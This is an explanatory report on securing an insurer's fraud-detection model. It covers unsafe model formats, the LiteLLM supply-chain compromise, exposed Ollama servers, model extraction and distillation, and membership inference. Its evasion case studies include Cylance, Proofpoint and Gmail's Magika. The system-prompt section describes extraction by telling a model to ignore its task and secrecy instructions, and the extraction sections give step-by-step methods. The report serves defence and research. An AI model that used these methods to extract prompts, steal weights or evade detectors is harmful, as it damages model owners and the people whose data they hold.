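| Pickle, for a complete model | Instructions for rebuilding the model | It can run any code by design. |
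| PyTorch, weights only | Weights in a restricted form of pickle | The user must get the model's code separately. |
| Keras archive | A text description of the model, with its weights | It can include Python code, which "safe mode" is meant to block. |
| Skops, for scikit-learn models | A text description of the model | The user has to review unfamiliar components. |
| ONNX | A model built from a fixed set of operations | Many scikit-learn models cannot be converted. |
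| XGBoost's JSON format | The trained model without executable code | It omits some settings needed for further training. |

The researchers looked for flaws in formats and settings that are described as secure but still store a complete model. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a malicious file run any code. These included the first officially registered vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. They also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that words such as "safe" in a setting's name or documentation increased users' trust in it. They conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading.

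The insurer's risk depends on the kind of model. XGBoost builds classifiers from decision trees, which suit tabular data such as claims, and its JSON format needs no executable code. A new language model with an unusual design is harder to load safely. The insurer can first open it on an isolated machine with no passwords, claims data or internet connection. It can also use one exact version of any custom code, so that it doesn't automatically download later changes made by the developer or by someone who has stolen the developer's account.

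Hubs provide some checks. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware, lists suspicious components in pickle files and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle, another large hub, does not publicly document comparable scanning of user-uploaded models. An attack on the hub itself could undermine such checks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion in July 2026 but no evidence of tampering with public models.

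### The LiteLLM compromise

Organisations download far more ordinary software than model files, and the software can be just as dangerous. In March 2026, criminals tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that lets an application call models from many providers through a single interface. Because it calls AI services, LiteLLM often runs on machines that hold keys to those services and to other systems.

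Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes new releases. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain what they believe happened next. The pipeline was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. This let the compromised scanner read the credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

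The attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The attackers left LiteLLM's public source code unchanged, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The two versions started the malicious code differently. In version 1.82.7, the code was hidden in a file that runs only when a program loads LiteLLM's proxy server, according to *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, an AI company that used the library. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes files with this ending every time it starts, so the code could run even if no program used LiteLLM. FutureSearch says the code also ran during installation.

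LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the code looked for: the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, credentials for the three largest cloud companies, database passwords, access tokens for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), and environment variables, where developers often store API keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's first report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), adds that if the code found a Kubernetes token, it read all the secrets in that group of machines and tried to install a lasting backdoor on each machine.

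A mistake in the attackers' code exposed them. In version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, the malicious code started another copy of Python, which processed the same file and started another copy, and so on until the computer crashed. This happened to a FutureSearch engineer whose code editor had a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM and had downloaded it automatically.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI runs the index and received the reports, so its figure is probably the most reliable. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 UTC that day to check for the bad versions.

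FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer period. Automated systems may download the same package many times, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy server, so neither figure is the number of victims.

Whether an organisation received a compromised version depended largely on how it had specified the library. Many developers ask for any recent version, so the installer picks the newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a compromised version. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of each component and a hash of its contents. The official LiteLLM container, a ready-made package for running the gateway, also used fixed versions and was unaffected. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service, who had left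 installation to the supplier, were unaffected too.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not respond to questions about the claim.

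CloudSEK (2026), a security vendor, gives much larger figures, linking the incident to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. These are counts of possible exposure, and CloudSEK says an organisation's presence in its data does not mean attackers broke in or stole anything. In *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), it adds that the malicious code did not necessarily run in every pipeline. CloudSEK sells monitoring for this kind of exposure, so it has a commercial interest in a large total.

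The credentials that the package stole still work after it is removed. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert about the attackers, warns that the group's associates are likely to use stolen data long after the first intrusion. If the insurer had installed version 1.82.8 on its training machine, it would have to replace every password and key on that machine and check whether anyone had used them to read claims or change the model.

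Waiting before installing new releases would have prevented most of the damage, since PyPI removed the packages on the same day. PyPI gives a three-day delay as an example, and the FBI suggests seven days. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that identifies known vulnerabilities and lets the fixes through. The owner also has to limit what the scanner can reach, given how the attackers used Trivy.

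LiteLLM has since separated the steps of its pipeline and begun replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Similar attacks have continued. LiteLLM reported in a later notice that in May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages for JavaScript developers and two on PyPI, one of them the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected that time.

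### Storing the weights

A thief who copies the weights file gets the exact model, without the thousands of queries that model extraction requires. An intruder who replaces the file can change the insurer's decisions without touching the training data. The insurer can record a hash of the approved file, store it where the serving machine cannot alter it, and check the file against it before loading the weights. It can also let the training system write new weights but give the serving system read-only access.

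Mistakes in cloud storage can defeat these precautions. In September 2023, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared open-source models through a link to a cloud storage account. The link gave access to the whole account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the incident exposed no customer data.

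The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files. According to Wiz, the shared models used a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code and waited for people to download and open the models. Wiz did not report that anyone had done so. To share a model safely, an owner can put it in a separate storage account, make the link read-only and set an early expiry date.

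### Serving the model

Other programs use the model by sending requests to a server that loads the weights and returns answers. Developers often test such a server on their own computer, where it needs no password because nobody else can reach it. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight language models, accepts requests only from the same machine by default and does not require a login. If a developer changes one setting so that colleagues can use the model, and no firewall blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can use it too.

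In September 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models ready to use. In January 2026, the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Their count is much higher partly because it covers 293 days of scanning, whereas Talos made a brief search of an existing index. A machine whose address changed during those months could be counted more than once. The SentinelLABS and Censys count also includes home computers, so it is not a count of businesses that left a server exposed.

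A stranger who finds an open server can use its processing power at the owner's expense. Ollama's interface also lets callers delete models or download new ones. If the insurer's fraud classifier ran on an open server, a fraudster could test invented claims on it without a broker's login. The insurer would have no account to suspend and might have no log of the queries.

Preventing this requires no knowledge of machine learning. The insurer can keep the server on an internal network, require users to log in, limit how many requests each user can make, and log the requests. The insurer should also scan its internet addresses regularly, because a developer may have started a server that the security team does not know about.

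### What the owner gains

In return for this work, the owner can inspect the model's weights and any training data it holds. If a fraudulent claim gets through, the insurer can run it again on the same weights, find similar records in the training data and retrain without them. It can also give its testers the weights, which lets them search for weaknesses more thoroughly than an outside attacker could. However, nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading the weights, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on detecting backdoors. An insurer that started from a downloaded model also cannot inspect that model's training data unless the developer has published it.

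The owner also decides when to change the model and its software. The insurer can keep the same weights for a year, test a replacement on old claims and return to the previous version if the new one performs worse. It can do the same with its libraries, which is how organisations with lock files avoided the bad versions of LiteLLM. But the owner has to install security fixes itself, and the system becomes less safe if it doesn't.

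Finally, the owner does not have to send its data to a model provider. Hugging Face benefited from this while investigating its July intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

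## Who has to defend against model theft and training-data leaks?

An outsider who can only send queries to the insurer's classifier may still be able to copy it or find out whose claims it was trained on. In version A, the insurer has to prevent both. In version C, the provider owns the weights and bears the loss if someone copies them, so the insurer does not have to protect them. But a user of the insurer's application may be able to extract the insurer's instruction, imitate a model the insurer fine-tuned, or recover the claims used to fine-tune it.

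### Calculating the weights from the answers

For the simplest classifiers, model extraction takes only school algebra. Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. For inputs x, weights w and bias b, the probability p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

where w·x means each weight times its input, added together. The attacker chooses x and receives p, so each answer gives one linear equation in which only the weights and the bias are unknown. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no query merely combines the others.

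Suppose a classifier has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first equation gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two results gives 2 and −1, and the attacker has the whole model.

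Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted yes-or-no classifiers by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service at the time. The number of queries depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not the amount of training data, so labelling a million claims gives an insurer no more protection than labelling a thousand. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service. The largest attack took 1,485 queries over two and a half minutes and cost $0.15.

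Decision trees need a different method because they sort inputs into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and give every input in a leaf the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact score to recognise which leaf a query had reached, then varied one feature of the query at a time to find the leaf's boundaries. They copied a 26-leaf tree on another commercial service, BigML, with 1,150 queries. Many fraud models combine a large number of trees. The researchers suspected that such combinations would be harder to copy exactly but did not test any.

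### Recovering one layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of several large commercial language models from their answers. Nobody has shown how to calculate all the weights of such a model this way. The last layer multiplies the hidden state, an internal list of numbers, by a large table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token.

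The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest version of Meta's original LLaMA model, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. Once an attacker has collected more than 4,096 lists, the new ones are combinations of the earlier ones, which reveals the length of the hidden state. Standard matrix algebra then recovers the last layer's weights, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

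No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed token for comparison, and then subtracted the amount they had added. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list.

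With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on its models. They extracted the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the length of the hidden state, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that their results were correct. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

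OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Zhou and colleagues say that providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias. These restrictions also hinder developers who use logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding callers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

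The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the deeper ones. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines the next layer down but reports only modest results. The attack is therefore mainly a lesson in interface design, since it depended on two features that had seemed harmless.

### Imitating a model's behaviour

An attacker can get a useful model without the original's parameters by training a substitute on its answers. With language models, this is a form of *distillation*, which AI companies also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The substitute gives similar answers to the kinds of prompts the attacker tried, while a copy made by recovering the parameters behaves like the original on every input, including those it gets wrong.

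A rough copy of a model can be enough for a fraudster. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Papernot and colleagues in which a copy that matched the original on only about 80% of inputs was still good enough to design inputs likely to fool the original.

The value of imitating a leading language model is less clear. Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that imitations mostly learned the original's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities. More recent complaints from providers suggest that copying has become more effective, partly because copiers now collect the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. However, most of this evidence comes from companies that stand to lose from copying.

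In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI said that over the past year Chinese companies had moved from extracting reasoning to longer processes that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train on preferences between answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. At about the same time, Google said that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Later that month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

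In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the companies reached American models through resellers, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The advisory contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025.

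China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly adds that others have also accused the American companies of training on data without permission.

Cloud customers are not responsible for any of this, but an owner that exposes its own model faces the same threat on a smaller scale. John Hultquist, a security executive at Google, warns that smaller companies running their own models are also at risk, particularly if they trained them on sensitive business data, The Decoder reports.

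### What a cloud customer still has to protect

In version C, the insurer's instruction to the model, called the *system prompt*, is probably the easiest asset for a user to steal. A user can tell the model to ignore its task and print its instructions. According to Zhou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reliably extracted system prompts with simple text requests, including from commercial products, and a tool called PLeak automates the search for requests that work. Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities alone, without the model printing any of the prompt. If the insurer tells the model to keep the prompt secret, a user can tell it to ignore that instruction too.

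A claimant who sends in a letter has little chance of extracting the system prompt because they never see the model's reply, but a broker who can question the model about a claim has a much better chance. The insurer should so assume brokers will read the prompt. It can keep its payment cap and its list of suspect garages in its own software, which applies them after the model answers.

Users may also be able to tell which model the insurer rents. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a method that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the system prompt was unknown. A fraudster who identified the model could open an account with the same provider and test claim letters on the same model.

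If the insurer fine-tunes a model on the provider's platform, the provider protects the weights, but the insurer decides who can query the fine-tuned model. Anyone with enough access could train an imitation on its answers. The insurer can reduce this risk by limiting access to the staff and brokers who need it.

Fine-tuning in-house can create another weakness. Suppose the owner downloads a public model, leaves most of it unchanged and trains only a new final layer. An attacker can download the same public model and calculate exactly what goes into the final layer for any input. Only that layer's weights are then unknown, and the attacker can solve for them much as in the logistic regression example. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted a private final layer under these conditions in 2021, according to Carlini and colleagues.

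### Finding records in the training data

The attacks described so far take an owner's investment, but others expose the people whose records the model was trained on. Membership inference identifies those records by the model's greater confidence about them, but some records are easy to predict even without training on them. One method therefore compares the probability the model gives a passage with the probabilities it gives slightly altered copies. If the original's probability is much higher, the model was probably trained on it.

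Membership inference works poorly on data from *pretraining*, the first and longest round of a language model's training. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which it did barely better than random guessing on models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Many earlier successes had come from differences between the test documents that were in the training data and those that weren't. For example, if all the training documents date from before 2023 and all the others from after, an attack can score well just by recognising old text.

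In *training-data extraction*, the attacker gets the model to output a training record word for word. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Training a model to be a helpful assistant does not remove what it has memorised. Zhou and colleagues report that one attack made ChatGPT output training data at about 150 times the normal rate.

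These results are compatible. Extraction succeeds if the attacker finds any memorised passages, and text that appeared many times in the training data is the easiest to find. In membership inference, the attacker must correctly determine whether one particular record was in the training data, and the model may have processed that record only once among billions of others.

Fine-tuning data is more exposed because there is less of it and the same text recurs more often. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 claim letters in three passes. If 150 of the letters come from one law firm and include its bank details, the model processes those details 450 times. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers have extracted personal information from fine-tuned models. The insurer can reduce the risk by deleting bank details, names and repeated passages before uploading the letters.

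A fraud classifier cannot output a claim letter, but it can still reveal information about its training data. Some less common classifiers store training examples as part of the model, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered handwritten digits from one by solving for its parameters. Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries other privacy attacks need. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's answers. By copying the model first and attacking the copy, Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed the faces of all 40 people in the training data with about a twentieth of the queries.

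The party that supplied the data usually has the most to lose from a leak. In version C, the provider supplied the pretraining data and the insurer supplied the letters for fine-tuning, even though the provider runs the training. In version B, the vendor trained the model on other companies' claims, so the insurer's own records are at risk only if the vendor also collects them for training.

### Which defences each party can use

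Zhao and colleagues call the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful a central problem in defending against extraction. The table shows who can apply four common defences and how each makes the model less useful to honest users. If a thief breaks into the provider or copies the weights out of an installed product, only differential privacy of these still helps, because it limits what the weights reveal about any single training record.

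| Defence | A: own classifier | B: installed product | C: cloud language model | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Insurer | Insurer, but only on its own copy | Provider on its API, insurer on its application | Busy brokers have to wait |
| Rounded or hidden probabilities | Insurer | Vendor, or insurer if the settings allow it | Provider for log-probabilities, insurer for the scores it displays | Borderline cases are harder to judge |
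| Monitoring | Insurer | Insurer, but only on its own copy | Provider across its customers, insurer across its users | More logging, and some false accusations |
| Differential privacy in training | Insurer | Vendor | Provider | Usually a less accurate model |

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. Carlini and colleagues needed millions to extract a model's last layer, but a broker could send the 41 queries for a simple classifier in one morning without looking suspicious. Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary customer could reach.

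Rounding probabilities offers limited protection. If the classifier in the worked example rounded its answers to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, which is still a good copy. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models similar to logistic regression, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the final verdicts. They also tested eight decision trees, and rounding to three or four places seriously weakened the attack on four of them.

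Withholding probabilities altogether slows extraction. An attacker who sees only "clear" or "suspicious" can raise the amount of an invented claim until the verdict changes, and repeat the search with other inputs. Each change marks a point on the boundary between the two verdicts, where w·x + b = 0. For yes-or-no classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. For models with more than two possible answers, they needed about 100 times as many. The insurer would lose little by showing the full score to its investigators and only the verdict to brokers.

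Monitoring may catch attackers who stay within the limits. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat existing methods for detecting malicious queries. However, the insurer in version A can check whether brokers later file the claims they test, which is information a general detector lacks. The insurer should call a broker who scores 300 claims and files four of them.

Providers have to look for patterns across many accounts instead. The three US agencies recommend that companies check for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and share information with each other. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. This is Anthropic's own estimate. Monitoring also has a clear gap, because copiers buy records of conversations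 that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter the answers they give to anyone they suspect of copying their model. This could harm honest customers. If the insurer sent a year's backlog of claim letters in one weekend, a provider might wrongly suspect it of copying and give it worse answers, and the insurer would have no obvious way to find out.

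*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training procedure M that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The trainer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding one claim to the training data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, so nobody can learn much from the model about whether that claim was in the data. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee is much weaker.

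The usual method limits how much each example can change the weights during a training step, then adds random noise to their combined change. This makes it harder for the model to memorise an unusual record, but it can also make it harder to learn a rare type of fraud. Zhou and colleagues report that, for language models, fine-tuning with differential privacy is nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. The guarantee applies to single records, so a claimant with ten claims in the data gets less protection unless the insurer treats all ten as one record.

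A customer cannot add differential privacy to training that a provider runs, but it can leave the model unchanged and put private examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe two methods, DP-ICL and PromptPATE, that divide these examples into separate groups, get the model's answers for each group and combine the answers so that no single example has much influence. Both methods work through ordinary commercial APIs.

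Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because no record affects the result, yet an attacker can recover all the weights with d + 1 queries. An insurer worried about both threats therefore has to protect its claimants' records during training and separately restrict what outsiders can learn from the scores.

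## What changes when the model is a product anyone can buy?

Rate limits and hidden scores help protect the insurer's own classifier, but they do little in version B, where a fraudster can test invented claims on a private copy of the same product. If the product works offline, neither the insurer nor the vendor sees the tests. A false claim that passes on the fraudster's copy will also pass at this insurer, and at any other, if they run the same version with the same settings.

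### Rehearsing on a private copy

The table shows what a gang has to do to find a kind of false claim that the model scores as honest.

| Task | A: own classifier | B: installed product |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Obtain a broker's login, or file real claims | Buy a licence, or bribe somebody at a company that has one |
| Test an idea | Without a login, wait weeks to learn whether the insurer paid | Wait a few seconds, often for a numerical score |
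| Avoid notice | Each failed attempt leaves a record with a name on it | Failed attempts leave no record outside the gang's machine |
| Study the model | Guess from a small number of answers | Take the software apart |
| Use the result | One insurer, until it retrains | Every customer, until the vendor issues an update |

The last row matters most to a gang deciding whether to attack. Suppose finding a trick costs £30,000 in wages and fees, and the trick earns £5,000 from each insurer before somebody notices. The gang loses £25,000 if it targets a single insurer with its own model, but makes £70,000 if it targets twenty insurers that use the same product.

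Several things can reduce this advantage. A vendor may sell only to licensed insurers, which makes a copy harder to get. Customers may choose different thresholds, so a score that leads one company to pay a claim may lead another to investigate it. Some products retrain on each buyer's records, so those copies gradually diverge from the gang's. If the product is hosted software, the gang has to run its tests on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can log them and close the account.

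The best-documented cases come from security software, which researchers can buy as easily as criminals can.

### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network, a model built from layers of simple calculations, to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to make the product approve most malware and how they found it.

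The researchers first turned on detailed logging in Cylance's product, which showed each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. They then studied the product's code, with help from patents and public talks. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the code contained the key because the product needed it to load the model. The researchers wrote a small program that called the product's scoring component, which let them score any file privately and watch how the product arrived at the result.

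The model used 7,000 features of each file. Many were hard to change without breaking the program, but others depended only on the text inside the file, and anyone can add text. The researchers had to work out which text the model associated with harmless software. They found a short list of program families for which the product could override the model's verdict, apparently because the model had misclassified them in the past. One was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that later training had biased the model towards it, so they bought the game, copied the text from its main file and added it to the end of a piece of malware.

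The malware was a version of Mimikatz, a tool often used to steal passwords, and its score rose from −852 to 999. The researchers had not altered the malicious code, and it still ran. Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten most common malware types of May 2019. When the researchers added the text several times to files in a sample of 384 malicious files, the product rated 88.5% as harmless.

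Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight published. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it got past one component in certain circumstances. The company updated its file-reading software to detect tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws, says that customers' machines received the patch automatically from 21 July. It also reports that the bypass worked about half the time in Cylance's own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker could easily find a file that passed.

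Accounts of the fix differ. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the new version detected every variation when SE Labs, a testing company Cylance had asked to check it, tried the researchers' techniques and some others. In September, Skylight Cyber said that the original trick still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Both may be right, since they describe different editions.

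The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published trick but not the researchers' general method. It judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to use that method, which would probably also work on other security products that use machine learning. It advised vendors to keep older methods, such as lists of known malware, alongside their models.

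### The Proofpoint copy

Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked Proofpoint's commercial spam filter without taking a copy of it apart. The filter wrote scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, a customer's badly configured mail server could return the message with the scores attached. An outsider could therefore send many different emails and collect the scores for each.

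In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code they used to train a copycat model on scored emails. By studying the copy, they could learn how to write emails that would score well on the original. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned to get past the live system. NIST, the US standards agency, listed the weakness in its National Vulnerability Database as CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020.

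Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of its email protection product had the weakness but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says the copied score was only an intermediate step in spam detection and played no part in detecting malware. It also says it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers used an additional filter whose scores changed continuously and differed for each recipient. A copy trained on last month's scores for one set of recipients would predict that filter's scores poorly. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses and said they could also stop adding the scores to messages.

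Pearce and Landers used model extraction followed by evasion. They had an approximation of the model, so their attack depended on it sharing the original's weaknesses. Skylight did not face this constraint because it had the exact model that customers were running.

### Why an input that fools one model fools another

When an attacker designs an input on a substitute model and then uses it on a different one, researchers call it a *transfer attack*. Logistic regression, the simple classifier from the previous section, shows why this often works. The insurer's classifier calculates a total, w·x + b, and flags the claim x if the total is above 0. A fraudster has a substitute with different weights, v. To lower the substitute's total most efficiently, the fraudster changes each input in proportion to its weight in v and in the opposite direction, so that the claim becomes x − kv for some small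 number k. The insurer's total then changes by

w·(−kv) = −k(w·v)

If w·v is positive, the change that makes the substitute misclassify the input also lowers the insurer's total. As an example, we can use the earlier classifier, with weights of 2 and −1, and set k to 0.4.

| Substitute's weights | Change to the claim | Effect on the insurer's total |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1.2) | (−0.6, +0.48) | −1.68 |
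| (0.5, 2) | (−0.2, −0.8) | +0.4 |

If the fraudster used the better substitute, a suspicious claim's total falls from 1 to −0.68 and the claim passes. With the worse one, the total rises to 1.4 and the claim looks more suspicious. Two models trained for the same job on similar data tend to give weight to the same features, so w·v is usually positive. Neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

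*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer on Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify an attachment's file type and help choose which scanner to run. Google had published Magika with the same weights, so anyone could practise attacks on an exact copy. The researchers, who worked at Google and had Gmail's permission, altered bytes that a file does not need in order to work. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, although they first had to remove its file extension and disguise it from other checks.

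They then tested how much safer Gmail would be if it used weights that Google had not published. The attacker could change any ten bytes of a file, even if this broke it. With access to the exact model, the attacker succeeded about 90% of the time. With one substitute model, trained from a different random starting point but with the same design, the rate fell to 35%. It rose again when the attacker trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, approaching the original rate as more were added. Giving the secret model a different design also made the attacks less likely to work, but not enough to stop them.

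Nasr and colleagues eventually developed a defence that keeps some details of the production model secret. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

Whether a success rate of 20% or 35% is low depends on the consequences of failure. A spammer can send the same message a thousand times, but a fraudulent claimant who fails may face an investigation. The claimant therefore needs something closer to certainty, which an exact copy of the model provides.

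Commercial antivirus products vary widely in how well they detect disguised malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a test in which researchers disguised malware with several existing tools and submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that at the time ran files through 70 antivirus engines from many companies. Most of the researchers' top ten products resisted well, but a few were weaker. Some of the other engines let through many samples from most of the tools. VirusTotal may run an engine with different settings from the installed product, so the result is only a rough guide to what a buyer would get. Still, it suggests that a buyer's protection depends heavily on the choice of vendor.

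*Phantomware* (2026), which proposes a new malware detector, notes that transfer attacks are more likely to work between similar models trained on similar data. But an attacker can transfer a strategy instead of a finished file. In *REPLICANT* (2026), McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a program against a substitute model until it learned which harmless code to add to a malicious Android app and when to try the result on the target, which answered only "malicious" or "benign". Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, this worked 82% more often, in relative terms, than sending the target the files that had fooled the substitute. All the targets were detectors from academic research, so the figure for commercial detectors could be quite different.

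An in-house model can have the same weakness if it started from a public one. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* warns that if an organisation reveals which open model it fine-tuned, attackers can practise their attacks on another model derived from it. The insurer can leave the open model's name out of its press releases without losing anything.

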